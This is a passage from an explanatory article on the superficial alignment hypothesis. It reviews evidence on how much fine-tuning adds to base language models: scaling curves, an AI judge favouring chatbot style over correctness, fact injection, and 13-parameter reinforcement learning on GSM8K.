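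Post-training also raised the best score SmolLM3 could reach, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. If post-training only made existing abilities easier to use, the best score should have stayed about the same. The rise could mean that the model learned something new, or that the team hadn't found the best programs for the pre-trained version. Post-training for both models also included training data for these two tests, which probably made the programs for the post-trained versions shorter.

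A short program can still contain a lot of knowledge. A four-digit phone extension takes about 13.3 bits, so 151 kilobytes can hold about 90,000 of them. The results show that the models needed little new information compared with what they already had, but they don't show that this information was only about style.

### Does training stop helping after a few examples?

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on growing numbers of examples in mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that take several steps. If a few examples were enough, scores should have levelled off early. Instead they kept rising, roughly according to

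accuracy ∝ (number of examples)^(1/b)

where b depends on the model and the task. If b were 4, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.8. The formula can hold only over a limited range, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

An AI model sorted the wrong answers by type. Format errors had largely levelled off after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the team added more examples.

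The type of training example also mattered. The team trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems, then tested both on GSM8K.

| Training examples | Correct answers | Answers an AI judge preferred |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA's general examples | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| Mathematics problems | 46.5% | 0.24% |

The judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was wrong more often, because that model wrote like a chatbot. LIMA's evidence came from preferences between answers, so it couldn't show whether 1,000 examples were enough for mathematics.

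Fine-tuning also added facts. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama 3's training data ended and fine-tuned the model on a direct question about each, such as who had the most-streamed song on Spotify in 2023. They then asked questions that needed a further step, such as who that singer's father is. Accuracy on these rose from 12% to 37%. For a copy that had first been trained to answer questions in several steps, it rose from 27% to 55%. That earlier training contained none of the new facts but helped the model use them.

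Rising accuracy in mathematics is weaker evidence that fine-tuning creates new ability. The Olmo 3 base model described earlier could already solve nearly all of a set of GSM8K problems, but not reliably on the first attempt. More examples could make a model more reliable at using a method it already has, and Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this explanation. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning can either draw out existing ability or create new ability, since good enough examples may teach behaviour that the model would not have produced by itself.

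Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a task can need little information for a good score and far more for an excellent one, so their definition includes the target score. With 151 kilobytes, Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K, but even their longest programs improved little on that. Their version of the hypothesis is therefore compatible with scores that keep rising with more data.

The reply works, but it makes the hypothesis less definite. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't say how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for the adaptation to count as superficial, so in their version superficiality is a matter of degree. A developer whose medical model must be right 95% of the time also can't rely on 70% being easy to reach.

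*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge more strictly, as only what a model can gain by adjusting its final output layer. By this measure, superficial changes account for a large part of alignment, especially in safety and avoiding toxic language, but mathematical reasoning needed deeper changes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that information can be easy to reach without being in a form that the last layer alone can use. In their tests, training only that layer produced neither short programs nor high scores.

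### Why a small change in weights can matter so much

Small changes to many weights add up if they all push the same way. Suppose a unit in the model has 4,096 inputs, each either +1 or −1. It multiplies each input by a weight of about 0.02 and adds up the results. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel, and the total is typically about

√4,096 × 0.02 = 1.3

Now suppose training changes every weight by just 0.001, or 5%, in whichever direction raises the total for this input. The total rises by

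4,096 × 0.001 = 4.1

which is about three times its usual size. Random changes as small as these would mostly cancel and move it by only about 0.06. Training doesn't change weights at random, because each step moves them in a direction that lowers the loss. Two models can therefore have nearly identical weights and still respond very differently to the kind of input they were trained on.

Because a model writes one word at a time, a small difference can then grow. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.51 and "No" 0.49, a tiny shift can make "No" the likelier first word, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that word.

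*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) improved an instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion weights by training only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Each number controlled how strongly to add a fixed random pattern to the model's weight matrices, so 13 numbers could change many weights.

With reinforcement learning, the model's GSM8K score rose from 76% to 91%. The size of that gain is uncertain, because a table in the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2%. The model's average score across six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all the weights.

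Supervised fine-tuning of 13 parameters reached only 83% on GSM8K, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because supervised training makes the model learn every detail of the example solutions, including their wording. In reinforcement learning, the model learns only from whether its final answer was right, which takes much less information to store.

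Twenty-six bytes are far too few to contain the rules of arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to solve many of the problems it had been getting wrong. This is good evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis in school mathematics, which probably appeared many times in the pre-training data. But this method could not teach a model the doses of a thousand new drugs, because a four-digit number takes 13.3 bits and 26 bytes have room for only 15 of them.
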